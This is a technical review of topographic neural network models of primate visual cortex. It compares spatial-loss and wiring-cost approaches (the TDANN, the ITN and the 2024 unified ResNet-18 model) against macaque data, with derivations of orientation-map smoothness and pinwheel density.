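The effect on dimensionality was clearer. Jozwik and colleagues used the participation ratio,

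$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i\lambda_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the responses along the $i$-th principal component. Ten components of equal variance give 10, and a population with nearly all its variance along one component gives a value near 1. To make the comparison fair, they drew 168 units at a time from each network and added noise like that in the recordings. Ordinary AlexNet's participation ratio exceeded that of IT by 3.71, while the TDANNs came much closer. A loss that makes neighbours alike should reduce the number of independent directions in a layer, so the drop itself is no surprise. It could have overshot, though, and at these weights it did not.

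The behavioural results did not clearly support the spatial loss. The test compared the models' patterns of errors with people's on 240 images. People saw an object for a tenth of a second, then chose which of two objects it had been. TDANNs with weights of 10 and 20 matched people about as well as ordinary AlexNet did, and those with larger weights did worse. Jozwik and colleagues then picked the 18 images on which AlexNet and the TDANN with a weight of 20 differed most. On these, the TDANN had a small advantage that was not statistically significant. They chose 20 as the best weight after seeing all these results, so the favourable results for that weight are somewhat optimistic.

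### The ITN: a price on every connection

Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2022), in *A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex*, objected that the TDANN imposes the functional order it is supposed to explain, since its loss is written in terms of measured responses. Their alternative, the interactive topographic network (ITN), puts the cost on the connections themselves. Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan had introduced such a cost in 1992, for a small network that learned to tell what an object was and where it was. The ITN's version for the connections between areas $a$ and $b$ is

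$$\mathcal L_w^{(a,b)}=\sum_{i,j}D_{ij}^2\,\frac{W_{ij}^2}{1+W_{ij}^2},$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the distance between units $i$ and $j$ and $W_{ij}$ is the weight of their connection. The sum over all pairs of connected areas, multiplied by a spatial weight $\lambda_w$, joins the task loss.

Doubling a connection's length quadruples its penalty. On the ITN's sheets of 32 by 32 units, the penalty for a connection between opposite corners is 1,922 times that for an equally strong one between adjacent units. The second factor levels off as connections get stronger: a weight of 0.1 gives 0.01, a weight of 1 gives 0.5 and a weight of 3 gives 0.9. The network can therefore keep a few strong long connections if the task needs them. Between areas, the model measures distance as if the sheets lay on top of one another, so a connection to the unit in the same position on the next sheet has no penalty.

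The network has three parts. The first is a ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network that Blauch and colleagues had already trained on faces, objects and scenes. It supplies the features, and its weights stay fixed. The second part consists of three IT areas (posterior, central and anterior), which are the only layers with sheets. The final layer has one output for each of 300 categories: 100 individual people, 100 kinds of object and 100 kinds of scene.

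Units within an IT area also influence each other through lateral connections, so activity develops over a series of time steps:

$$x_t=(1-\beta)\,z_{t-1}+\beta\,\bigl(W_{\text{lat}}\,r_{t-1}+W_{\text{ff}}\,r^{\text{below}}_{t-1}\bigr).$$

Here $W_{\text{lat}}$ holds the lateral weights, $W_{\text{ff}}$ the feedforward weights from the area below, and $\beta$ sets how quickly new input replaces old activity. After each step, layer normalization subtracts the area's mean activity from every unit, divides by the standard deviation and adds a learned constant, giving $z_t$. Setting the negative values of $z_t$ to zero gives the output $r_t$.

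The main model adds two rules about the sign of connections. In the brain, a neuron generally either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, so each area of the model has one sheet of excitatory units and a parallel sheet of inhibitory ones. Long-range connections between cortical areas come mostly from excitatory neurons, so in the ITN only the excitatory units project to the next area.

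### Patches in the ITN, and where they fall

The trained model recognised 86.4% of the faces, 81.8% of the objects and 65.9% of the scenes. All three areas had clusters of units preferring each domain, and clusters for the same domain lay roughly above one another from area to area, because the penalty on feedforward connections is smallest there. The 2020 TDANN's rule works within each layer separately, so it does not push the model's two sheets to line up. Excitatory and inhibitory units at the same position in the ITN had strongly correlated responses, and this pairing disappeared when the researchers trained without the wiring penalty.

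Some of the maps make the units' preferences look more clear-cut than they are. A unit counts as face-selective if a t-test comparing its responses to faces with its responses to everything else gives p below 0.001. With 10,000 validation images per domain, a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations would pass. Shi and colleagues used a d′ threshold of 0.2 for their recordings from macaque face patches, which is about five times as large.

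The domains are also ordered internally. Correlations between units fell smoothly with distance even when all the images showed objects. Within the face, object and scene clusters, gradients separated male from female faces, animate from inanimate things, and indoor from outdoor scenes.

The clusters appeared in different places each time Blauch and colleagues trained the network from new starting weights, whereas the layout of human VTC is similar from person to person. In 2025 they addressed this with a simpler ITN that also penalised the length of connections from a retinotopic input sheet to the first topographic area. They showed the network faces and objects at smaller sizes than scenes, as people tend to see them. In every run, faces and scenes ended up at opposite ends of the topographic sheet, with faces near the input from the centre of gaze and scenes near the input from the periphery.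 When Blauch and colleagues removed the penalty on retinotopic connections, the clusters survived but their positions varied again. The modellers chose the viewing sizes, and they gave faces and objects the same ones, so size cannot explain the separation between those two.

### Lesions

If the face cluster were strictly a module, destroying it would ruin face recognition and spare everything else. Blauch and colleagues tested this by setting the activity of units in a circular patch of the anterior area to zero at every time step. The patch covered 20% of the area and was centred on the peak of selectivity for one domain. They measured recognition in all three domains.

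Every such lesion damaged the targeted domain most, but it also caused smaller, statistically significant losses in the other two. This could be because a circle fits an irregular patch poorly and silences some units outside it. The researchers therefore also tried silencing the 20% of units most selective for the domain, wherever they lay. The result was much the same, so the circle's poor fit explains only part of the losses in the other domains.

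Blauch and colleagues conclude that the organization is highly specialised but not strictly modular. They support this with a second analysis, in which they tried to tell individual categories apart using only the responses of each unit and its neighbours, about a hundred units at a time. Every neighbourhood carried above-chance information about every domain, including those its units did not prefer.

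Layer normalization complicates the lesion result a little. Each unit's activity depends on the mean and spread of the whole area, so silencing a fifth of the units could disturb the rest even if the silenced units had no part in recognising faces. Comparing each lesion with a random one of the same size would help separate this general disturbance from the effect of damaging a code that the domains share. The comparison with patients is also loose. The model gets no chance to relearn after damage, and Blauch and colleagues centred their lesions to imitate the most selective deficits seen in patients.

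### Short wires were not enough

The most important finding came from removing the constraints. Blauch and colleagues built seven architectures, trained each with a range of spatial weights, and chose the weight that gave each one its most ordered map.

| Separate excitatory and inhibitory units | Only excitation between areas | Learned lateral connections | Topography |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | weak |
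| no | no | yes | weak |
| yes | no | yes | somewhat stronger |
| yes | no | no | somewhat stronger again |
| no | yes | no | as strong as the main model's |
| no | yes | yes | as strong as the main model's |
| yes | yes | yes | strong (main model) |

A wiring penalty and a demanding task produced only weak order in the map. Adding the rule that areas excite each other was enough to restore the order, with or without separate inhibitory units. The map also formed without lateral connections, but these feedforward versions lost more than four percentage points of accuracy.

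A small calculation shows why the sign of the weights matters. Suppose two neighbouring units both receive short connections from the same two units below, whose activities are independent and equally variable. If the first neighbour has weights (1, 1) and the second has (1, −1), their summed inputs have a correlation of zero, even though they share the same short connections. If negative weights are forbidden and the second unit has (1, 0.2) instead, the correlation is 0.83. Positive weights from a shared local pool make neighbours respond alike, and the wiring penalty is what makes the pool local and shared.

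Something must also stop all the units in the sheet from responding alike. The task does this in part, because units that all respond identically cannot distinguish 300 categories. Layer normalization does the rest by creating competition, since raising some units' activity relative to the mean lowers others'. Without it, most versions were too unstable to train, and those that did train had weaker topography. Blauch and colleagues compare their simplest successful version with Kohonen's self-organizing map, which also combines cooperation between neighbours with competition across the whole sheet. Strong topography in this framework therefore depends on excitation between areas, competition and a task, as well as short connections.

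In the main architecture, raising the spatial weight tenfold cut the wiring cost about seventeenfold and lowered accuracy by less than 0.5% in relative terms. The seventeenfold drop overstates how much the wiring shortened, because a network can also lower this cost by shrinking its weights, and layer normalization makes up for some of the lost activity. Blauch and colleagues therefore also averaged the squared length of only the strongest 1% of connections. This measure fell until the spatial weight reached 0.1, then levelled off and rose. The manuscript gives the main model's spatial weight as 0.05 in its methods and 0.5 in its results. The discrepancy matters because raising the weight further still shortens the strongest connections at 0.05 but no longer does at 0.5.

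Blauch and colleagues also report that tolerance to rotated objects stopped increasing once signals reached the IT areas. The same happened in a version without a wiring cost, so they attribute this to the non-convolutional layers. They also report that the main model laid out a set of artificial object pictures from macaque experiments less cleanly than macaque IT does. A version trained only on ImageNet did better with those pictures but lacked human-like skill with faces.

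### Similar responses or short connections

The 2020 TDANN specifies how similar the responses of two units at a given distance should be, without constraining their connections. The ITN instead penalises connections and does not specify how similar responses should be. The ITN's approach is better for explaining why cortex has maps, because its correlations fall with distance without being directly trained to do so. The difference between the models is smaller than this suggests, though, because Blauch and colleagues chose each architecture's spatial weight to maximise this relation between correlation and distance. They therefore selected for the result even though they did not train for it.

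The constraint-removal experiment bears on the assumption behind Lee and DiCarlo's proxy, that neurons with similar responses are the ones that need to be connected. This was not automatically true in the ITN, where networks with short wiring and unrestricted connection signs had largely disordered maps. In Koulakov and Chklovskii's calculations for V1, order likewise appeared only if neurons connected preferentially to others of similar orientation. The excitation rule creates a comparable preference in the ITN, and it has the advantage of being a known fact about cortex. If the brain's maps do come from saving wire, the similarity loss is a reasonable summary of the result, but it doesn't explain why neurons with similar responses would be connected.

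Conversely, a loss on response similarity can shorten wires. Margalit et al. (2024) report that their TDANN, which also rewards similar responses, ends up with shorter connections between areas, although its loss has no term for their length. Similar responses and short wires therefore tend to occur together in trained networks, which makes it harder to tell from a finished map which of them produced it.

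The proxy nevertheless spread for practical reasons. It needs only the units' activities and positions, so modellers can apply it to convolutional layers. The wiring cost cannot work there in the same way, because weight sharing gives a filter the same connections at every image position. The ITN's early stages are therefore an ordinary ResNet, and the model has no V1 map to compare with cortex.

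The comparison with macaque data also favours the TDANN. Its sheet has a size in millimetres, and its face clusters were compared with a measured purity curve, though that test has weaknesses. The ITN's coordinates run from 0 to 1, and Blauch and colleagues claim only a qualitative match to how correlation falls with distance in macaque IT.

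## One spatial loss for the whole ventral stream: how the 2024 network is built and its V1 maps

The ITN and the 2020 TDANN have no V1 map, so they cannot show whether a single pressure produces both pinwheels and face patches. In 2024 Margalit, Lee and colleagues, in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, put eight layers of one network on sheets and trained them all with the same spatial loss. Margalit had set out the idea in a 2022 Stanford dissertation, *A unified model of the structure and function of primate visual cortex*.

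### Eight sheets sized like human cortex

The network is a ResNet-18, which is smaller than the ResNet-50 used in the ITN. Margalit and colleagues skipped the first layer to save computation and gave each later layer its own square sheet. They matched each layer to a region of the human visual system and sized its sheet from estimates of that region's surface area. The V1 sheet, for example, is as large as the part of human V1 that processes the central 7 degrees of vision.

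| Layers | Units per layer | Sheet area | Neighbourhood width | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 200,704 | 5.7 mm² | 0.047 mm | retina |
| 4 and 5 | 100,352 | 13.5 cm² | 1.6 mm | V1 |
| 6 | 50,176 | 12 cm² | 4 mm | V2 |
| 7 | 50,176 | 5 cm² | 2.5 mm | V4 |
| 8 and 9 | 25,088 | 49 cm² | 31 mm | VTC |

The spatial loss compares only units in the same neighbourhood, a window on the sheet. Window widths follow the reach of lateral connections in macaque cortex, scaled up for human brains. In V1, the measured reach would leave too few units in each window, so the researchers use 1.6 millimetres, a value they acknowledge is inaccurate.

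The V1 layer has only about 74 units per square millimetre because its sheet is large, so a window holds roughly 190. Zhang, Tang and Yu identified about 2,800 neurons per square millimetre in macaque V1 using a microscope.

The task loss is SimCLR, a form of self-supervised learning. The training program makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours. The loss is low when the network gives similar outputs for two copies of one photograph and dissimilar outputs for copies of different photographs. The full objective adds the spatial losses of the eight layers:

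$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\sum_{k=2}^{9}\alpha_k\,\mathrm{SL}_k,\qquad \alpha_k=0.25 .$$

Margalit and colleagues trained the network on ImageNet for 200 epochs from five random initializations. The model's ranges below span those five runs.

### The absolute and the relative spatial loss

Take the $n$ pairs of units in one window. For pair $i$, let $r_i$ be the correlation between the two units' responses across a batch of images, and let $d_i$ be the distance between them in millimetres. The inverse distance

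$$D_i=\frac{1}{d_i+1}$$

is 1 for two units at the same spot, 0.5 at one millimetre, and close to 0 far away. Margalit and colleagues tested two ways of comparing $r$ with $D$:

$$\mathrm{SL}_{\text{abs}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert r_i-D_i\rvert,\qquad \mathrm{SL}_{\text{rel}}=1-\mathrm{Corr}(r,D).$$

The absolute loss, like that of the 2020 TDANN, is the average difference between each pair's response correlation and a target set by the distance between the two units. The relative loss, which the final model uses, correlates the list of response similarities with the list of inverse distances, without setting a target for any single pair. It is 0 when similarity and inverse distance are perfectly correlated, 1 when they are uncorrelated, and 2 when they are perfectly anticorrelated, meaning that more distant units respond more similarly.

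Three units, A, B and C, illustrate the difference. They lie on a line, with B a quarter of the way from A to C. The response correlation is 0.50 between A and B, 0.25 between B and C, and 0.20 between A and C, so closer units respond more similarly. The first three rows place these units on sheets of different scales. In the last row, all three units respond almost identically, but the closest pair is the least similar.

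| Sheet | Distances AB, BC, AC | $D$ | $r$ | $\mathrm{SL}_{\text{abs}}$ | $\mathrm{SL}_{\text{rel}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTC | 1, 3, 4 mm | 0.50, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| V1 | 0.4, 1.2, 1.6 mm | 0.71, 0.45, 0.38 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| retina | 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 mm | 0.99, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.014 |
| retina | 0.01, 0.03, 0.04 mm | 0.99, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.96, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.016 | 1.66 |

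For the V1 row, the absolute loss is $(0.21+0.20+0.18)/3\approx0.20$. The correlation between $r$ and $D$ in that row is 0.999, so the relative loss is almost zero.

The absolute loss fails on the retina sheet because the window there is so small that even units in opposite corners have an inverse distance of 0.94. The loss is low only if nearly every pair correlates above 0.9, but a layer whose units all respond alike can represent very little about an image. In the table, the absolute loss is about forty times higher for the well-ordered units than for the near-identical, badly ordered ones, while the relative loss is lower for the well-ordered units.

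V1 has a milder version of the same problem. The average pair of units in a 1.6-millimetre window has an inverse distance above 0.5, which is a high target correlation for units that should prefer different orientations. The absolute loss gave orientation maps with an average smoothness of 0.40, against 0.71 for the relative loss. It also gave 0.89 pinwheels per squared column spacing against 2.14, though with five runs each that difference was not significant (p = 0.09). Margalit and colleagues used a spatial weight of 0.25 for both losses, but they had selected it for the relative loss, so the absolute loss might do somewhat better at a different weight.

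They suggest from this result that the circuits that shape local correlations should scale with the surface area of a cortical region. Under the relative loss, similarity can fall off over centimetres in VTC and over a millimetre or two in V1. The evidence for such scaling is indirect, because the modellers set the window widths themselves and no one has yet identified a circuit with this property.

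### Arranging the units before training

Lee and DiCarlo could place their units at random because fc6 has no weight sharing, so each unit's weights could change independently to make it more like its neighbours. The 2024 network is convolutional, and its fourth layer has only 128 filters, each copied to 784 places on a 28-by-28 grid. If the copies were placed at random, filter 5 might be next to filter 40 in one part of the layer and next to filter 90 in another. Making neighbours alike everywhere would then require filter 5 to resemble both, and eventually all the filters to resemble each other.

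Margalit and colleagues avoid this by looking for positions that allow a smooth map before they train the final network. Training has six steps:

1. Train a ResNet-18 on the task loss alone.
2. Place each unit in the part of the sheet that corresponds to its receptive field, which gives the sheet coarse retinotopy.
3. Swap units within small windows so that neighbours respond alike to gratings.
4. Freeze all positions permanently.
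5. Reset every weight in the network to a random value.
6. Train the network from scratch on the task loss and the spatial loss together.

In the third step, the program picks a window at random and computes the response correlations between all the units in it. It then swaps the positions of two randomly chosen units and undoes the swap if the spatial loss goes up. It tries 500 swaps in each of 10,000 windows, or five million in total.

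Suppose the three units from the earlier example lie at 0, 1 and 4 millimetres in the order A, B, C, but A and C are now the most similar pair, with a correlation of 0.50. The correlation is 0.25 for B and C and 0.20 for A and B, so the relative loss is 1.74. Exchanging B and C puts A and C one millimetre apart and lowers the loss to 0, so the program keeps the new arrangement.

The gratings are images of parallel stripes. The code page from Margalit, Lee and colleagues lists one set of 640, which combines 8 orientations, 8 spatial frequencies, 5 phases (shifts of the stripes) and 2 colour schemes. The V1 tests described below use gratings of the same design, so the program probably sorts the units by their responses to the same images later used to measure how well sorted they are.

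Margalit and colleagues justify the gratings by analogy with retinal waves, the spontaneous activity that sweeps across the retina like moving edges before birth and helps to organise the visual system. The analogy is imperfect because the responses that guide the swaps come from a network already trained on more than a million photographs. The same objection applies to *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization*, in which Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the model to MT, a cortical area specialised for motion. They call the pre-arranged positions an experience-independent scaffold, but they sort the units by the responses of a network trained on video.

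Resetting the weights removes every learned orientation preference, so the frozen positions cannot contain a finished orientation map and retain only which copies of which filters lie near each other. *Beyond topography* (2025) calls the method a hybrid because the units' locations come from an already trained network and the constraint during training acts only on the weights.

### The V1 layer against macaque cortex

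Researchers have found that early network layers predict V1 responses best, and Margalit and colleagues treat layer 4 as the model's V1. No human orientation maps are detailed enough for the comparison, so the team uses macaque data and measures that do not depend on physical scale.

The model has four controls. The task-only network goes through the same procedure with a spatial weight of zero, so it has the pre-arranged positions but no spatial loss. The unoptimized network has random weights and random positions. The other two are self-organizing maps on grids of 128 by 128 units. One learns from hand-chosen features (position, orientation, spatial frequency and colour), and the other from the responses of AlexNet's first layer to 50,000 photographs.

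| | Sharply tuned units | Smoothness, orientation | Smoothness, spatial frequency | Pinwheels per squared column spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque V1 | 45% | 0.68 | 0.53 | about 3.1 |
| 2024 TDANN | 20–31% | 0.64–0.83 | 0.38–0.54 | 2.0–2.3 |
| Task-only network | 35–50% | 0.28–0.39 | 0.23–0.36 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Unoptimized network | 1–3% | 0.03–0.04 | 0.02–0.03 | 0 |
| Hand-crafted self-organizing map | 0% | 0.92 | 0.79–0.81 | 3.7–4.5 |
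| Self-organizing map of AlexNet | 0% | 0.81–0.86 | 0.83–0.86 | 0 |

Sharpness of tuning is the model's weakest result. The measure is circular variance,

$$\mathrm{CV}=1-\frac{\bigl|\sum_k r_k e^{2i\theta_k}\bigr|}{\sum_k r_k},$$

where $r_k$ is the response to orientation $\theta_k$. It is 0 for a unit that responds to one orientation only and 1 for a unit that responds equally to all. A unit counts as sharply tuned below 0.6. With eight orientations, a unit that gives 10 to its favourite, 5 to the two nearest and 1 to the other five has a circular variance of 0.41 and passes easily.

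Between a fifth and a third of the TDANN's units pass, compared with 45% of macaque neurons. The task-only network comes much closer to the macaque figure, so the spatial loss makes individual units less like V1 neurons. This is a natural side effect, since broadly tuned units are easier to correlate with their neighbours. Preferences for horizontal and vertical edges are over-represented in both trained networks, as they are in macaque V1, so this bias does not depend on the spatial loss.

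To measure smoothness, Margalit and colleagues take the quarter of units with the strongest tuning and plot the average difference in preferred orientation against distance. If $x_0$ is the difference for the closest pairs and $x_{\max}$ is the largest difference on the curve, the score is

$$S=\frac{x_{\max}-x_0}{x_0}.$$

The scores can be roughly converted to degrees. When all orientations are equally common, the preferred orientations of two unrelated units differ by 45 degrees on average. If the largest difference is at that level, macaque V1's score of 0.68 means that the closest pairs differ by about 27 degrees. On the same assumption, the closest pairs differ by 25 to 27 degrees in the TDANN, 32 to 35 in the task-only network, and more than 43 in the unoptimized network.

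The TDANN matches macaque smoothness well, but the macaque figure is reconstructed from the pixel-based maps of Nauhaus and colleagues. This matters more for spatial frequency, where the TDANN scores 0.38 to 0.54 and only its highest scores reach the macaque value of 0.53. The cell-by-cell data of Zhang, Tang and Yu suggest that the true macaque value is lower, which would favour the TDANN and perhaps also the task-only network, whose best score of 0.36 is just below the TDANN's worst.

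To find pinwheels, the researchers interpolate the orientation map onto a grid and discard points where the preferred orientations of nearby units differ too much. They then go around the eight pixels bordering each remaining point and add up the changes in preferred orientation. They count the point as a pinwheel if the total is large enough in either direction, with cut-offs chosen to match pinwheels that people had marked by eye. Every run of the TDANN had a lower pinwheel density than the value of about 3.1 shared by several mammal species, and the average was about two-thirds of that value. The paper gives the macaque density per square millimetre and the model's per squared column spacing. These units are equal only if columns repeat every millimetre, which the paper assumes is roughly true in macaques.

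The model's orientation preferences repeat about every 3.5 millimetres, compared with about 1 millimetre in macaques. Margalit and colleagues attribute the difference partly to modelling human cortex, and report that adding units to the network corrects it but requires more computation. The window size may also contribute. The loss never compares units more than 2.3 millimetres apart, the diagonal of a window, so it does not specify a full cycle of 3.5 millimetres. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that a self-organizing map repeats less often when its neighbourhood is wider. Similarly, a larger network should shorten the cycle because it allows narrower windows.

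The colour comparison adds little. The model's colour map shows which units respond more strongly to red and cyan gratings than to black and white ones. The macaque map is a reconstruction of Margaret Livingstone and David Hubel's 1984 staining for cytochrome oxidase, the enzyme that marks blobs, so it shows tissue chemistry and not the colour preferences of neurons. The accepted manuscript also reports the same smoothness figures for colour as for spatial frequency (0.38 to 0.54 in the model, 0.53 in macaques), which looks like a copying error.

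The self-organizing maps are too smooth, and their units are all too broadly tuned. This is partly because of how the researchers ran them. The hand-crafted map has a neighbourhood width of 2.5 grid steps, adapted from a 1998 study, and the width strongly affects smoothness. For the TDANN's spatial weight, by contrast, the researchers searched for the value that best matched brain data. A self-organizing map with equally carefully chosen settings might have matched macaque smoothness, though probably not macaque tuning.

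### What the spatial loss costs, and how the weight was chosen

To measure object recognition, Margalit and colleagues froze the trained network and fitted a linear classifier to its final layer. The median TDANN classified 43.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and the median task-only network 48.5%. All five task-only runs beat all five TDANN runs, which gives p = 0.008, the lowest possible value for this test with five runs per group. Zhou, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TDSNNs*, used a similar spatial loss in a spiking network, whose units send brief pulses as neurons do, and found no drop in accuracy, so topography does not always reduce accuracy.

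The spatial weight is the main free parameter. Margalit and colleagues trained networks at many weights and compared each network with the brain on several measures. Maps were absent at zero, orderly at intermediate weights and degraded at high ones. The team chose 0.25, where most measures came closest to brain data.

The agreement with cortex at a weight of 0.25 is therefore partly a product of selection. A match on any one benchmark shows that some weight can produce it, which is weaker evidence than predicting the match in advance. The selection is still informative, because the same weight had to work for two very different regions, V1 and VTC, and could easily have failed to. If V1 had required a weight of 0.01 and VTC a weight of 5, there would have been no unified model.

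Based on V1 alone, a smaller spatial loss weight would have been the better choice. The share of sharply tuned units was closest to macaque V1 at low weights, and orientation smoothness was closest at 0.1. Of the V1 measures, only pinwheel density was best at 0.25, where most of the VTC measures also peaked. Margalit and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.25 as the acceptable range, so the 0.25 they use is the upper limit.

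Results from other groups offer limited independent support. Gu and colleagues favour a weight of 0.5 for their MT model, but their formula divides the relative loss by two, so this is equivalent to 0.25 in the original. At that weight, the model had 24 pinwheels in a 4-square-millimetre patch, or 6 per square millimetre, against an estimated 4.9 in macaque MT. Pinwheel density reached a local minimum there and rose again at a weight of 1.25, and at 2.5 the map became uniform. The agreement between models of different areas is striking, but Gu and colleagues also chose their weight by its match to macaque data. Their task loss is not SimCLR either, so equal weights need not give the spatial loss equal influence.

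Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) kept the weight of 0.25 and the rest of the training recipe when they built models for stimulation experiments in monkeys (*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*). They trained on other combinations of images, some with added face photographs. The models' early layers again had orientation maps with pinwheels, which shows that the recipe carries over to new images, although they did not repeat the numerical V1 benchmarks.

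### How much of the map comes from the arranged positions

The task-only network shows how much order the positions supply without the spatial loss. Its smoothness is 0.28 to 0.39, roughly half the TDANN's average of 0.71. If the positions supplied no order, it should be close to the unoptimized network's 0.03.

The share is larger in degrees. Using the conversion above, the closest pairs of units differ by 10 to 13 degrees less than unrelated units do in the task-only network, and by 18 to 20 degrees less in the TDANN. By this estimate, more than half of the local order in the TDANN's orientation map is present before the spatial loss has any effect on the weights.

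This is puzzling because the reset erases the orientation preferences that the swapping used. Weight sharing may explain it. Copies of one filter have the same preferred orientation whatever that filter learns, and they respond alike to gratings, so swapping would tend to bring them together. If a quarter of the closest pairs were copies of the same filter and the rest were unrelated, the smoothness score would be $0.25/0.75\approx0.33$, in the middle of the task-only range. Margalit and colleagues do not report how many neighbours share a filter, so this is a guess. Counting them in the released positions would test it.

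The spiking networks of Zhou and colleagues support the same conclusion. They are built the same way, including the swaps guided by gratings. The smoothness of their V1-like layer was 0.57 without the spatial loss and 0.76 with it. If both versions used the arranged positions, the spatial loss raised smoothness by only 0.19.

The spatial loss has a greater effect on the larger pattern. The task-only network had fewer than one pinwheel per squared column spacing, while the TDANN had at least two. In the MT model, Gu and colleagues found that a spatial weight of zero gave a fragmented map with too many pinwheels. The methods may explain why the counts went in opposite directions, since Margalit and colleagues discard places where neighbouring units have inconsistent preferences, which is where a fragmented map would have spurious pinwheels. In both models, arranging the units in space and training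 them on a task was not enough to produce a cortex-like map.

Two controls are missing. The task-only and unoptimized networks differ in both weights and positions, so the gap between them reflects both ordinary training and sorting. A task-only network with unsorted positions would separate the two effects. A network trained with the spatial loss on unsorted positions would show whether sorting is necessary. Margalit and colleagues argue that a smooth map is highly unlikely without sorting, which is plausible given the problem of shared filters.

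A TDANN trained on noise or simple artificial patterns instead of photographs still developed V1-like organization, but not VTC-like organization. The V1-like organization therefore seems to depend mainly on the spatial loss, the arranged positions of the units and a task that keeps them from becoming identical.

Without weight sharing, a network's units do not need to be sorted. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* introduces the All-TNN, which gives every unit its own weights and has a loss that makes neighbouring units' weights similar. Its first layer develops smooth orientation maps, and an otherwise identical network without the smoothness loss does not. The order has to come from the loss, because no earlier network has sorted the units. But this loss acts on weights, whereas the 2024 TDANN's acts on responses, so the result does not show how well the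 TDANN's loss would perform without sorted positions.

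## How many pinwheels a random smooth map has, and what the count proves

Margalit and colleagues counted 2.0 to 2.3 pinwheels per squared column spacing in the 2024 TDANN, and several mammals have about 3.1. A smooth but otherwise random map, the baseline for judging both numbers, has π or somewhat more, which is already close to the mammalian value.

### Pinwheels as zeros of a random field

The arrow sum that gives a pixel's preferred orientation also gives the field that theorists work with. At each point $x$ of the cortical sheet,

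$$z(x)=\sum_k r_k(x)\,e^{2i\theta_k}=R(x)+i\,I(x).$$

Half the phase of $z$ is the preferred orientation, and the length of $z$ roughly measures how sharply the point is tuned. Close to a pinwheel centre the phase takes every value, so a continuous $z$ must be zero at the centre, as Afgoustidis (2015) explains in *Orientation Maps in V1 and Non-Euclidean Geometry*. $R$ is zero along one set of curves on the sheet and $I$ along another, and the pinwheels are the points where the two sets cross. The zero curves of two unrelated wavy surfaces cross all over the sheet, so pinwheels need no special cause.

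To count them, suppose that $z$ is a Gaussian random field, the sum of many waves with random phases. Suppose also that its statistics are the same at every place and in every direction, and scale it so that $R$ and $I$ each have variance 1. The expected number of pinwheels per unit area is then

$$\rho=\bigl\langle\,\delta(R)\,\delta(I)\,\lvert\partial_xR\,\partial_yI-\partial_yR\,\partial_xI\rvert\,\bigr\rangle ,$$

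where the angle brackets mean an average over all such fields. The delta functions pick out the points where both parts vanish, and the last factor converts areas in the plane of $R$ and $I$ into areas on the sheet. At any one point of such a field the values are independent of the slopes, so the average splits into two factors.

The factor for the values is the probability density of two independent Gaussian variables at zero, $1/(2\pi)$.

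The factor for the slopes depends on the wavenumber $k$, which is $2\pi$ divided by the wavelength. Each of the four slopes has variance $s^2=\langle k^2\rangle/2$, because the mean squared slope divides equally between the two directions on the sheet. The expression between the bars is the area of a parallelogram whose sides are the gradients of $R$ and $I$. One side has a mean length of $s\sqrt{\pi/2}$, the other rises above it by $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$ on average, and the mean area is $s^2$. Multiplying the two factors gives

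$$\rho=\frac{1}{2\pi}\cdot\frac{\langle k^2\rangle}{2}=\frac{\langle k^2\rangle}{4\pi}.$$

If all the waves have the same wavelength $\Lambda$, equal to the column spacing, then $k=2\pi/\Lambda$ and $\rho=\pi/\Lambda^2$. Fred Wolf and Theo Geisel derived this result for orientation maps, and Michael Berry and Mark Dennis found it independently for waves of a single wavelength.

For a spacing of 1 mm, $k$ is 6.28 per millimetre and $k^2$ is 39.5, and dividing by $4\pi$ gives 3.14 pinwheels per square millimetre. Halving the spacing to 0.5 mm quadruples the density to 12.6 per square millimetre, but there are still π pinwheels per squared spacing.

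Real maps mix a range of wavelengths. If the spacing is $2\pi$ divided by the mean wavenumber, the pinwheel density per squared spacing becomes $\pi\,(1+v)$, where $v$ is the variance of the wavenumber $k$ divided by its squared mean. Since $v$ cannot be negative, the density is at least $\pi$, and it rises as the range widens. All the maps below have a mean spacing of 1 mm.

| Random map | Pinwheels per mm² |
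|---|---|
| One wavelength, 1 mm | 3.14 |
| Half the power at 1.25 mm, half at 0.83 mm | 3.27 |
| Half the power at 2 mm, half at 0.67 mm | 3.93 |
| White noise blurred with a Gaussian filter 0.14 mm wide | 4.00 |

The last row matters most for models. Blurred noise has four pinwheels per squared spacing at any filter width, so any analysis that smooths a disordered map before counting pinwheels will find many.

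The rise above π depends on how one defines the spacing. Afgoustidis (2015), in *Monochromaticity of Orientation Maps in V1 Implies Minimum Variance for Hypercolumn Size*, argues for defining it by the root-mean-square wavenumber, because that determines how often a straight line across a random map meets a given orientation. With this definition, the density is π for every spectrum.

### The densities measured in mammals

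In 2010 Kaschube, Wolf and colleagues reported that tree shrews, ferrets and galagos (small nocturnal primates) have nearly the same pinwheel density. Schottdorf, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Random wiring, ganglion cell mosaics, and the functional architecture*, reanalysed those maps with the same automated method and added maps from cats.

| Animals | Maps | Pinwheels per squared column spacing | 95% interval |
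|---|---|---|---|
| Ferret | 82 | 3.14 | 3.06–3.23 |
| Ferret reared in the dark | 21 | 3.30 | 3.16–3.42 |
| Cat | 13 | 3.24 | 3.06–3.42 |
| Tree shrew | 26 | 3.08 | 2.99–3.16 |
| Galago | 9 | 3.12 | 2.93–3.27 |

Macaques are not in the table, so modellers who use 3.1 as the macaque value are assuming that macaques follow the same rule.

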